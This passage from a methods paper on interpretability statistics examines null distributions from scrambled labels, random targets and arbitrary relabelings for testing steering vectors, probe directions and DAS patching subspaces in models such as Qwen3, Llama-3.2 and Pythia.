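The gate limits the share of the effect that the null can reproduce, and it is stricter than comparing averages because it uses the upper end of the confidence interval. It doesn't provide a p-value, and the three scrambles, one per random seed, couldn't give one below 1/4. The confidence intervals come from resampling questions, so they don't measure how much the result would vary across other scrambles.

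### Results in four models

The effects below are percentages of the shift that changing the expert's recommendation produces. Each model has 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two interventions, two nulls and three seeds.

| Model | Effect of the cue on answers | Held-out R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Comparisons passing the 0.50 gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
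| Qwen3-1.7B | 68 points | 0.94 | 0.00% | −0.02% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 points | 0.97 | −0.001% | 0.012% | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 points | 0.95 | 0.28% | 0.00% | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 points | 0.94 | −0.06% | 0.05% | 6 |

The R² is nearly the same in all four models, even though the cue affects Llama-3.2-1B's answers less than half as much as it affects the other models' answers. How well a direction recovers the cue is therefore a poor indicator of how much the cue affects a model's answers.

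All the intervention effects are tiny, as expected, because the expert's sentence is still in the prompt and the model can read it there without going through the edited position. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither intervention had a detectable effect, so there was no effect for a null to reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, the replacement intervention had an effect distinguishable from zero, but it was only about 0.01% of the real shift.

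Erasing the cue direction had the largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.28 percent, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. The covariance-matched directions had small effects in the opposite direction, between −0.03 and −0.10 percent, which is why the cue direction beat them so easily. The scrambled directions had effects of 0.18, 0.22 and 0.17 percent, or 61 to 76 percent of the cue effect, so the result failed the gate. The cue direction still had a larger effect than all three scrambles, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the three seeds. The permutation formula gives p = 1/4, which is almost uninformative because it is the lowest value possible with three scrambles.

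### Realized edit size

Edits can still differ in size when every direction has length 1. Erasing a direction v moves the state by |h·v|, the size of the state's component along v. Replacing moves it by |(h(X′) − h(X))·v|, the size of the contrast's component along v. Eftekharizadeh measured these edit sizes for every direction.

For erasing in Llama-3.2-3B, edits along the scrambled-label directions were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those along the cue direction, so larger edits don't explain why the scrambled directions did so well. Edits along the covariance-matched directions were about 1.9 times as large as the cue direction's. In Qwen3-8B, the edits were 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the cue direction's for the scrambled labels and 3.3 to 3.5 times as large for the covariance-matched directions. These larger edits could inflate the null effects and make the cue direction look worse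 than it is.

The one pass has the opposite problem. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing met the full criterion against both nulls in all three seeds. The scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23 percent of the cue direction's effect, and the covariance-matched ones 1 to 4 percent. But the scrambled edits were 36 to 39 percent as large as the cue's, and the covariance-matched edits 8 to 9 percent. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, as it should be for edits this small, the scrambled directions had roughly half as much effect per unit of edit as the cue direction. That is close to the gate's threshold, and the upper end of a confidence interval would probably exceed it.

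Eftekharizadeh reports the pass without rescaling it and lists the unequal edits as an alternative explanation. The design allows a second explanation, because the expert agrees with the answer under discussion when endorsing X and disagrees with it when endorsing X′. A real effect could reflect that disagreement rather than which option the expert named.

Replacing makes a larger edit along the cue direction than along a scrambled one, because the cue direction is fitted to point along the contrasts. Nearly the full length of each contrast lies along the cue direction, while only part of it lies along a scrambled direction. A fair comparison needs edits of equal size, for example by scaling the cue's edit down to match each scramble's.

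When researchers add a steering vector instead, the state moves by exactly the length of the vector, so equal lengths do mean equal edits. The output can still change by different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For a small vector of strength c along v,

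KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. For every vector, real or null, they search for the c that gives a KL between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at the behavior of interest. A vector can then win only by having more effect on the behavior for the same general disturbance.

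### Leftover signal in scrambled directions

One objection to shuffled-label nulls is that a direction fitted on shuffled labels may still contain the real signal. The reruns would then partly measure the real effect, and the share of the original result they reproduce would overstate how much of it comes from the fitting procedure.

The amount of leftover signal is easy to calculate for steering vectors built from matched pairs. Suppose each of n pair differences is the true direction plus noise:

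d_i = μ + e_i

Let s be the typical length of the noise divided by the length of μ, and suppose the noise is spread over many dimensions, so that it is nearly perpendicular to μ. Scrambling multiplies each difference by a random sign ε_i, which is +1 or −1. The scrambled steering vector is

v = (average of ε_i) μ + (1/n) Σ ε_i e_i

The average of n random signs is about Z/√n, where Z is a standard normal variable. The noise term has a length of about s‖μ‖/√n. Writing u for the unit vector along μ and w for a unit vector perpendicular to it,

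v ≈ (‖μ‖/√n)(Zu + sw)

and so the squared cosine between v and μ is

cos² ≈ Z² / (Z² + s²)

Collecting ten times as many pairs doesn't give a cleaner scrambled direction. More pairs shrink the remaining signal and the noise by the same factor, and rescaling the vector restores both.

The median absolute cosine is 0.56 with s = 1 and 0.22 with s = 3. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have an absolute cosine of around 0.01, so even the noisier case is far above the random baseline.

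This applies only after rescaling. With 128 pairs and s = 1, the raw scrambled vector is about an eighth as long as the real one. If a pipeline adds the raw vectors, the real vector will almost always have more effect because it is longer. The test is still valid, but a rejection then shows that the pair differences agree with one another, which a researcher could have learned without running the model.

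### Measured alignment in Qwen3-14B

Luo and colleagues measured the leftover signal in a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' false claims. They averaged the differences between 128 matched pairs and compared the result with 320 random directions, 320 directions from the space of the top eight principal components, and 320 sign-flipped vectors. The table compares the sign-flipped vectors' cosines with the formula.

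| Cosine between scrambled and real vectors | Formula, s = 1 | Formula, s = 3 | Measured by Luo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 95th percentile | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Share at 0.5 or above | 28% | 4% | 25% |

The measurements look like the s = 1 case, but the close match is partly luck. Real pair differences vary mostly along a few axes, which breaks the assumption that the noise is spread out. If all the differences lay along one line, flipping signs could only give back that line, however weak the average signal. Luo and colleagues report that their earlier signal-to-noise heuristic also fitted this case by coincidence. Across 21 combinations of data set and layer, its correlation with the measured spread was only 0.26.

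Their replacement is the ratio

A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where rms is the root mean square and u is now the direction of the observed average. A measures how much of each difference lies along that direction, whether it comes from signal or noise. It correlated with the spread of the cosines at 0.98 in the same 21 cases, where the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. A researcher can also compute the cosines directly, since they require only the stored activations.

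Signal left over in the sign-flipped vectors affected the test. The real vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 units. None of the random or principal-component directions matched this, but 4 of the 320 sign-flipped vectors did, for a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. That passes the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. All four had cosines above 0.80 with the real vector.

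Across all 960 null vectors, the effect rose steeply with the vector's cosine to the real vector and then flattened. Vectors with a cosine near 0 had 29 percent of the real vector's effect, those near 0.3 had 73 percent, and those near 0.9 had 97 percent. Because the effect flattens, a sign-flip test can barely distinguish the real vector from the null vectors that are better aligned with it.

Signal left over after shuffling can make a real effect harder to detect, but it doesn't invalidate the p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, there is no real signal to leave over, so the false positive rate is unaffected. The p-value is valid only if the two prompts in each pair are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. In this data set, the desired answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so a vector that only made the model say "No" more often could also pass the test.

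Luo and colleagues checked for something like this by giving the model facts that the simulated user got either wrong or right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the steering vector raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right, which suggests that it made the model more likely to oppose the user in general rather than more truthful.

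Balancing the signs makes their average zero, which removes the first term in the formula for v and with it the leftover μ. In later experiments, Luo and colleagues drew signs so that every block of 16 pairs had eight positive and eight negative. A vector for continuing English text in French passed all of their tests with these nulls in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But the p-value is no longer guaranteed to be valid, as with other balanced permutations.

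### How much leftover signal explains the cue result

Scrambled directions retain some signal, so the 61 to 76 percent in Llama-3.2-3B is not enough to conclude that most of the effect comes from the fitting procedure and has nothing to do with the cue. Each scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of the real contrasts, and the R² of 0.95 means that at least 95 percent of the contrasts' squared length lies in the space spanned by the differences between options. Scrambling the labels therefore changes a direction mostly within that space.

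The relevant quantity for a given question is how much of the scrambled direction lies along that question's own X-to-X′ direction. With only two options, relabeling would just flip the sign, and because the noise is so small, nearly all of the signal would remain. With more options, less of it would remain. If the contrasts were spread evenly over seven options, the differences would span six dimensions, and the average squared cosine between the scrambled direction and the question's own direction would be about 1/6.

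Eftekharizadeh does not report these cosines, but the edit sizes give a good estimate. Replacing moves the state by the part of the contrast that lies along the direction, and the cue direction captures nearly all of the contrast. The size of the scrambled edit divided by the size of the cue edit is therefore close to the absolute cosine between the scrambled direction and the contrast. The median ratio was 0.36 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-3B it was "well under half", so the squared cosine for a typical question was below a quarter.

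The same edit sizes put a rough limit on how much the leftover signal could contribute. For a small edit, erasing v changes the readout by about

−(h·v)(g·v)

where g is the gradient, which shows how the readout responds to movement in each direction. Reversing v reverses both factors and leaves the product unchanged. Leftover signal therefore doesn't cancel out over scrambles, as it tends to when researchers add vectors that are as likely to point one way as the other. It gives the null a nonzero mean.

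If the readout responded only to movement along the question's own cue direction, erasing a scrambled direction with cosine c to it would reproduce about c² of the effect on average, which is a quarter or less. The average could be higher if the other parts of the state consistently pushed the same way. But the scrambled and real erasures were about the same size, so even perfect agreement would reproduce only about |c| of the effect, which is less than half.

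The scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76 percent. Leftover signal along the cue direction therefore accounts for some of this, but probably not all. The estimate relies on medians and a linear approximation, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that erasing directions for the wrong pair of options also moves the readout. That is evidence against the specific claim that the model uses the direction for the right pair.

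A researcher could settle this with a few hundred scrambles by plotting each one's effect against its vector's squared cosine with the cue direction. The effect at a squared cosine of zero estimates what the pipeline produces without any leftover signal, and the increase above that value shows how much depends on the cue direction. The researcher could also fit the same pipeline to contrasts that never involved the cue, such as two paraphrases of the same question, with edits matched in size.

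### Vectors optimized toward a target output

A researcher can optimize a steering vector by writing text that exhibits a behavior, then using gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model is likely to produce that text. This method may have no class labels to shuffle, so the reruns use random target behaviors instead.

This null matters because optimized vectors can make a model produce almost anything. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) optimized a 768-number vector for each target sentence in GPT-2, a small early language model. Adding a sentence's vector at a middle layer made the model reproduce that sentence almost perfectly. In a test on 64 sentences from books, they optimized eight vectors per sentence, each from a random starting point. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors recovered the sentence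 exactly.

Subramani and colleagues also tried two kinds of meaningless target: the same book sentences with their tokens shuffled, and random tokens in sequences of matching length. The model recovered the shuffled sentences less well than the real ones, and the random tokens least well. They conclude that the vectors rely on what the model has learned about language rather than simply storing the target.

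Later work reproduced much longer texts. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze the model's weights and trained one vector as an extra input token in front of the text. This differs slightly from adding a vector to the residual stream, but the optimization is similar. Given a single trained vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

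The limit depends on how surprising the text is to the model. A token to which the model gives probability p requires −log₂ p bits, and Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector could supply about 4,900 bits for book text and 4,500 for random words. Random words use up these bits in fewer tokens because the model can't predict them. A typical steering target needs far fewer bits, such as about 20 for a refusal that had a one-in-a-million chance before steering.

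These token counts are somewhat high because they require only 99 percent accuracy when the model sees the correct preceding text at each step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues show in *Progressive Cramming* (2026) that one early error can make all the text after it wrong. Vectors with 99.96 percent accuracy on the 1,568-token texts averaged only 40 percent when the model generated the text on its own. But with a method that lengthens the text one token at a time, they recovered an average of 1,438 tokens exactly.

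The successful vectors don't seem to represent the text in a way the model can use for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues put a trained vector in front of a passage and its multiple-choice question, and accuracy fell even though the original passage was still there. They describe the mechanism as "brittle steering". They also found that different learning rates produced equally good vectors that were nearly perpendicular to one another. An optimized vector's success is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents anything in the model.

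### A null of random target behaviors

For an optimized vector, reaching the target is like a probe's accuracy on its own training data. With no limit on the vector's length, nearly every behavior would succeed and the p-value would be close to 1. A useful test needs a limit on length and a statistic that doesn't saturate. It could run as follows:

1. Write the real behavior as target text for a set of training prompts and a separate set of test prompts.
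2. Before any optimization, assemble a large pool of other behaviors in the same form. If the real target is the same text for every prompt, the others should be too.
3. Keep the behaviors whose target text has about the same number of tokens and the same total log-probability on these prompts before steering.
4. For each remaining behavior, optimize a vector with the same prompts, layer search, restarts, stopping rule and maximum length as for the real one.
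5. Measure how much each vector raises the log-probability of its own target on the test prompts, and apply the usual p-value formula.

Matching random targets to the real behavior by length alone would make the test far too easy to pass. Suppose the refusal that needs 20 bits is seven tokens long. Seven tokens drawn at random from Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 need at least 119 bits on average, so the optimizer would have to supply about six times as much information. The real behavior would pass even if there were nothing special about it. In the experiments with shuffled sentences and random words, the less predictable text was also harder to produce.

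Two targets with the same total probability can still pose different optimization problems, for example if one is a fluent sentence and the other is six common words followed by a very rare one. It is safer to draw the pool of targets from coherent behaviors, such as mentioning a particular animal or ending with a particular phrase, and to match the probabilities token by token where possible.

To avoid choosing one maximum length, the researcher can instead measure the length of the shortest vector that reaches a fixed success rate on the test prompts. If a real behavior needs a shorter vector than all 199 matched random behaviors, its p-value is 1/200. Vectors of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, so the researcher should also record the KL divergence on neutral prompts, or limit that instead of the length.

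If the researcher tried ten behaviors and reported the one that worked best, each rerun has to try ten from the pool and keep the best. Beating 199 matched behaviors shows that the model is unusually easy to push toward refusal, perhaps because training has already prepared it to refuse, but the vector may not be the one the model uses when it refuses.

No published study appears to have built this full null distribution for steering vectors. Subramani and colleagues came closest by using random targets matched for length. However, they didn't match baseline probability or limit the vectors' norm, and they compared average recovery instead of computing a p-value. CausalGym uses arbitrary words as a similar control for patching.

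## Patching subspaces retrained on mismatched counterfactuals

For a patching subspace, each rerun retrains DAS on shuffled counterfactual answers. The loss depends on the model's output, so DAS can succeed by linking a class the model represents to an answer it would never normally give. Researchers have tested for this with one pair of meaningless answers and with random networks, but not yet with a full null distribution.

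### One training step

We can work through a training step by hand in the two-unit network that computes "x_1 and x_2". The base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and DAS searches for a direction a that represents x_1.

1. Run the network on both inputs and save the hidden states, h_b = (−0.34, 0.94) and h_s = (0.60, 1.28). Their difference is Δ = (0.94, 0.34).
2. Patch along the current direction, which gives h_b + (a·Δ)a. If DAS starts at a = (1, 0), the patched state is (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54.
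3. Compare the output with the causal model's counterfactual answer. The answer should be true, which needs a sum above 1.8, so the patched network is wrong.
4. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust a to make the correct answer more likely.

The patch changes the sum by (a·Δ)(a·g), where g = (1, 1) is the gradient of the sum with respect to the hidden state. The gradient of this product with respect to a is

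(a·g)Δ + (a·Δ)g

The first term pulls a toward the difference between the two inputs, and the second pulls it toward the direction that changes the output. Here they add up to (1.88, 1.28). Since a has a fixed length, only the part perpendicular to a, (0, 1.28), changes it. Adding 0.2 times that part to a and rescaling gives a = (0.97, 0.25). The patched state now sums to 1.81, so the output is true.

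Now suppose a scramble has changed the counterfactual answer to false. The hidden states, Δ and g are unchanged, but the loss now moves a in the opposite direction. The step gives a = (0.97, −0.25), and the sum falls to 1.19.

In a language model, g varies from pair to pair and depends on which words the loss compares, while Δ depends only on the inputs. Scrambling the answers therefore leaves intact the information about the source that DAS can use, and changes only what DAS has to connect that information to.

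### Mismatched answers and arbitrary words

The table shows the two main ways to scramble the answers, using two sentence pairs in which the verb has to agree with the subject. Each pair is patched in both directions.

| Base | Source | Real answer | Mismatched answer | Arbitrary relabeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The author near the senators | The authors near the senators | are | is | give |
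| The authors near the senators | The author near the senators | is | are | dog |
| The guard behind the managers | The guards behind the managers | are | are | give |
| The guards behind the managers | The guard behind the managers | is | is | dog |

With the mismatched answers, the patch should leave the verb alone for authors and switch it for guards. Nothing about these pairs indicates what it should do for farmers. DAS may be able to memorize the training pairs if it has enough dimensions, but on new pairs with scrambled answers it will be right about half the time. (The two directions of a pair should stay together in the shuffle, for the same reason that prompts about the same city should.)

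Under arbitrary relabeling, the rule that a plural source means "give" and a singular one means "dog" still extends to farmers. The model never used this rule, but DAS can learn it if the model represents number at that site and some direction there affects the odds of "give" against "dog".

A DAS result will nearly always beat a null of mismatched answers, because only the real answers follow a rule. Beating that null shows that DAS can implement the rule through this site, which is a much weaker claim than that the model itself does so. Relabeling the answers arbitrarily is a better test of that stronger claim. If DAS does as well with "dog" and "give" as with "is" and "are", the real result is no evidence that the model connects number to verbs at that site.

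Mismatched answers are still useful for finding the score of a subspace that ignores the source. If 66 percent of the counterfactual answers are "No", a patch that always produces "No" has an IIA of 66 percent. Subspaces retrained on shuffled answers with the same frequencies will also learn to produce this constant answer, so a score of 66 percent won't be unusual in the null distribution.

### CausalGym's control task

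CausalGym is the best-known use of arbitrary relabeling for DAS. It has 29 tasks about English grammar, most of them adapted from an earlier test suite for language models. Each task contrasts two kinds of sentence that call for different next words, such as "John walked because", which calls for "he", and "Jane walked because", which calls for "she". Arora and colleagues trained one direction for each layer and each region of the sentence on 400 pairs, then tested it on 100 others. Each pair appears in both orders, so there are 200 distinct pairs for training and 50 for testing.

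For the control task, they replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give" and kept the classes. Selectivity, named after Hewitt and Liang's measure for probes, is the drop from the real task to the control task. The table gives averages over all 29 tasks for four sizes of Pythia. The last column is a bound calculated from the DAS figures.

| Model | DAS score | Probe score | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | DAS score on the control task |
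| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 | at least 2.10 |
| Pythia-160m | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 | at least 5.00 |
| Pythia-1b | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 | at least 7.40 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 | at least 7.47 |

The scores are log odds-ratios. In Pythia-1b, patching along the DAS direction multiplies the odds of the source's answer by about 46,000, while patching along the probe's direction multiplies them by about 39, though the probe is more selective. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's output during training.

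Subtracting selectivity from the score gives only a lower bound on the control score. The score takes the best region in each layer and averages over layers. Selectivity subtracts the control result at each region first, then takes the region with the largest difference. Suppose a layer has two regions. One scores 10 on the real task and 9 on the control task, and the other scores 6 and 2. The layer's score is 10, its control score is 9, and its selectivity is 4, which comes from the second region. Subtracting selectivity from the score gives 6, which is below the control score of 9.

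The largest difference between real and control scores is always at least as big as the largest real score minus the largest control score. The control score of DAS in Pythia-1b must therefore be at least 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.40, so meaningless words reproduce at least 69 percent of the real effect. The lower bound is 53 percent in the smallest model and 75 percent in the largest. DAS does about twice as well on the meaningless words "dog" and "give" as probes do on the real answers.

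The probe's selectivity is higher than its own score because its control result can be negative. Renaming the classes doesn't change the probe's direction, so the control result is only the side effect of the same patch on the odds of "give" against "dog". If the real result at some region is 3 and the patch lowers the odds of "give" by 1, the difference is 4. Taking the largest difference over regions favors regions where this happens. DAS benefits less because it retrains to make "give" more likely. But a probe with no side effects would still have a selectivity of 3.66 in Pythia-1b, so negative control results don't fully explain why DAS has lower selectivity.

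### Swapped positions in the released code

The exact figures should be read with some caution because Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that CausalGym's released code passes the token positions of the base and source sentences to its interventions in the wrong order. This has no effect when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the end of the patched region. On 19 of the 29 tasks, these counts differ for 12 to 100 percent of the training pairs, and the code reads the wrong token for those pairs.

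Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the order and reran these 19 tasks on the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. They compared each method with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a site from the source run and involves no learning. The typical score of a class-mean direction, as a percentage of the whole-state score, rose from 58–78 percent to 96–98 percent, and probes rose to a similar level. DAS scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching and beat every other method on all 19 tasks. The mistake had made the simpler methods look worse than they are, but it doesn't explain DAS's lead.

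The selectivity figures for Pythia-1b were computed with the uncorrected code, so the gap between 3.34 and 4.24 could change. The other ten tasks are unaffected, and they show the same problem with DAS. One of them tests whether a model predicts "any" after a sentence beginning with "No athlete" and "some" after one beginning with "The athlete". In Pythia-31m, DAS scores 5.16 on this task with a selectivity of 0.66, so at least 87 percent of the effect also appears with "dog" and "give". The probe scores only 2.04, but its selectivity is 1.88.

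A similar task with "ever" and "never" shows the problem even more clearly. Pythia-14m gets it right only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Copying the whole state has an effect of just 0.10, but DAS scores 5.50. That score alone would make the direction look like a strong finding, even though there is little or no correct behavior for it to explain.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also used the published tables to compare the selectivity of DAS and whole-state patching. On the typical task, DAS was more selective only in the two smallest of nine models. These tables contain the position error as well.

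### From one control task to a null distribution

"Dog" and "give" are one draw from a very large set of possible words. They might be unusually easy or hard for DAS to produce, and a single control result can't show which. Even if the real answers beat them, the p-value formula gives 1/2. A full test could run as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of unrelated word pairs. Keep those whose words are about as probable as the real answers on these prompts before any patching.
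2. Draw 199 pairs and assign the two words to the two classes at random.
3. For each pair, train DAS at every layer and region, with the same data, number of steps and restarts as for the real answers.
4. Score the directions on held-out sentence pairs. Take the best region in each layer and average over layers, as in the real analysis.
5. Apply the usual p-value formula, and report the share of the real score that the average rerun reproduces.

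As with steering targets, very improbable words may be harder to produce. But they also leave DAS more room to reduce its loss, which is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the desired answer. The loss starts at 1.2 if the answer is "are" with a probability of 30 percent before patching, and at 13.8 if it is "give" with a probability of one in a million. If the real and arbitrary answers aren't matched for frequency, the difference could therefore favor either set.

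Arora and colleagues chose the learning rate by training on the real tasks in their three smallest models. In Pythia-14m, raising it from 0.001 to 0.005 increased the final DAS score from 1.63 to 3.91. Reruns should therefore repeat this tuning, along with any other choice that depended on the real answers.

In Pythia-1b, arbitrary words reproduce more than two-thirds of the effect, yet the real answers could well get the lowest possible p-value. Reporting that share is therefore at least as important as reporting the p-value.

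### DAS in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so anything DAS finds in it comes from the search and from structure that arose by chance. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on such a network when they introduced the method. In their task, the input is four objects, and the correct output is true if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false.

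They first trained networks with 16 or 32 units per layer to do the task perfectly. At the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 88 to 100 percent for a causal model that stores whether each pair matches. It reached only 49 to 52 percent for an alternative that stores the identity of the first object. Both causal models give the right answer on every ordinary input, but their counterfactual answers differ. The alternative is therefore similar to an arbitrary relabeling, with a consistent rule that the network may not follow, and DAS failed to fit it. (These are scores on the training pairs for the best of three random seeds.)

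The comparison was much closer in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS reached 100 percent for the relation between the two words that differ and up to 96 percent for the identity of one of them. The small gap isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting, because Geiger and colleagues decomposed the subspace for the relation and found that it consisted almost entirely of the two word identities.

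They then ran DAS on frozen random networks whose accuracy on the matching task was 50 percent, which is chance. The input always had 16 dimensions, and the hidden layer varied in size. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the IIA. The IIA increased as the hidden layer grew to be orders of magnitude larger than the input. Geiger and colleagues take this to show that DAS can't create new behavior out of random structure, but can search through the large amount of it in wide networks.

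Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space involves k(d − k) free parameters, so the number of candidate subspaces grows quickly with layer width. An 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-unit layer, for example, takes 64 parameters. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to use. It typically selected 5 to 10 percent of a 4,096-dimensional state for each variable, or roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million free parameters.

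Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. The task was to say whether a price lies between two bounds. A causal model that checks the price against both bounds reached 86 percent IIA, close to Alpaca's 85 percent accuracy. At the best-studied site, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the IIA from 83 to 53 percent, but this is only a random-direction baseline.

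The stricter comparison used a randomly initialized LLaMA-7B, which got nearly every question wrong. Boundless DAS, trained on its first layer, reached an IIA between 0 and 69 percent depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66 percent. Wu and colleagues found that at the higher-scoring tokens, the subspace made the model answer "yes" or "no" but didn't distinguish between them. They also found subspaces that made it answer "dog" or "give". The best token beat the constant guess by three points, a margin that may come entirely from picking the best of several tokens.

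Wu and colleagues then tested whether the subspaces found in the random model would still work after changes to the task, such as new price bounds, irrelevant text before the question, or "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The IIA fell to 0 percent after every change, and also when they moved the subspace to a LLaMA-7B with different random weights. In Alpaca, the IIA stayed within a few points of the original after the same task changes.

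These results fit two opposing views of DAS. One is that DAS is too expressive for its success to count as evidence about what a trained model does, because it can produce "dog" and "give" from random weights. The other, held by Wu and colleagues, is that robustness checks already expose causal structure that arose by chance, even though very large models may contain more of it.

For the random LLaMA-7B, the robustness checks are convincing. They may be less useful for an arbitrary relabeling in a trained model, where the class is usually real and only its link to the answer is new. If Pythia represents plural subjects in much the same way after an irrelevant opening sentence, a direction that maps "plural" to "give" would probably still work with that sentence added. CausalGym's control directions already work on sentences outside the training set. Robustness checks can show that a subspace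 carries a stable variable, but we need reruns with arbitrary answers to tell whether the model connects that variable to the real answers.

CausalGym also shows that a direction found by chance can pass an ordinary held-out test. Arora and colleagues ran DAS on checkpoints of Pythia-1b and found causal effects in all of them, including the untrained model. The test sentences weren't in DAS's training set, but they came from the same templates. Even random layers pass along some information about which words were in the prompt, so DAS can find a direction that separates the classes and affects the output.

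As with "dog" and "give", a single random network provides only one draw from the null distribution. Repeating the search on many random networks would produce the random-weights null that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes.

### Unrestricted maps

DAS can only rotate the state before swapping part of it. Without this restriction, the test can become meaningless. Sutter and colleagues (2025), whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss, show that causal abstraction is vacuous if the map between the network's states and the causal model's variables can be any function.

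To see why, suppose the map is a lookup table that gives every hidden state an arbitrary label with two parts, one for the variable and one for everything else. An interchange combines the source's first part with the base's second part, and the table converts the new label back into a hidden state. The researcher can fill in the table so that this state always produces the desired answer, as long as different inputs have different hidden states and the network can produce each answer from some state. The IIA would then be perfect because of how the researcher filled in the table.

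Such a table would do equally well on mismatched answers for the pairs it covers, so reruns scored on those pairs would all reach 100 percent and the p-value would be 1. A flexible map that has to generalize, such as a trained neural network, is harder to judge without running the test. Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map can sometimes have a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, and suggest that the map may have learned the task itself.

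### Dormant pathways

A direction can also pass a test of its effect by combining two unrelated properties. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. One part of the direction differs between the base and source inputs but has no influence on the output. The other part could influence the output but normally stays constant. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the first part to change the second.

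Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h_2 + h_3

The first unit has no influence on the output, the second is always 0 without patching, and the third carries the signal. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), so the output is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but here the third unit is unchanged and the change in output comes entirely from the second.

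Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. The correct completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced how the model passes along the position of the repeated name, and one MLP layer seemed to play no significant part. An MLP layer processes each token separately, after the attention layer has moved information between tokens. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in this layer have no influence on its output, so illusions could easily arise there.

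They trained DAS to find one direction for name position inside the MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name and how often the answer changed. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the preference reversed on average.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
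| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't influence the output is removed, but the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the model's computation.

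Several developers of DAS disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the test would also reject the third unit of the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct direction. The direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising the third unit by 0.8 and lowering the second by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remaining direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the original effect.

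This counterexample depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so the correct direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network influences the output and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. Both directions fail without rescaling, so the three-unit network doesn't support using the test in either form.

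The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right, and Wu and colleagues call this result a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the model's preference for the correct name can fall by about half without any change in behavior, for example when that name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same answer, so three with an effect this size could change it together.

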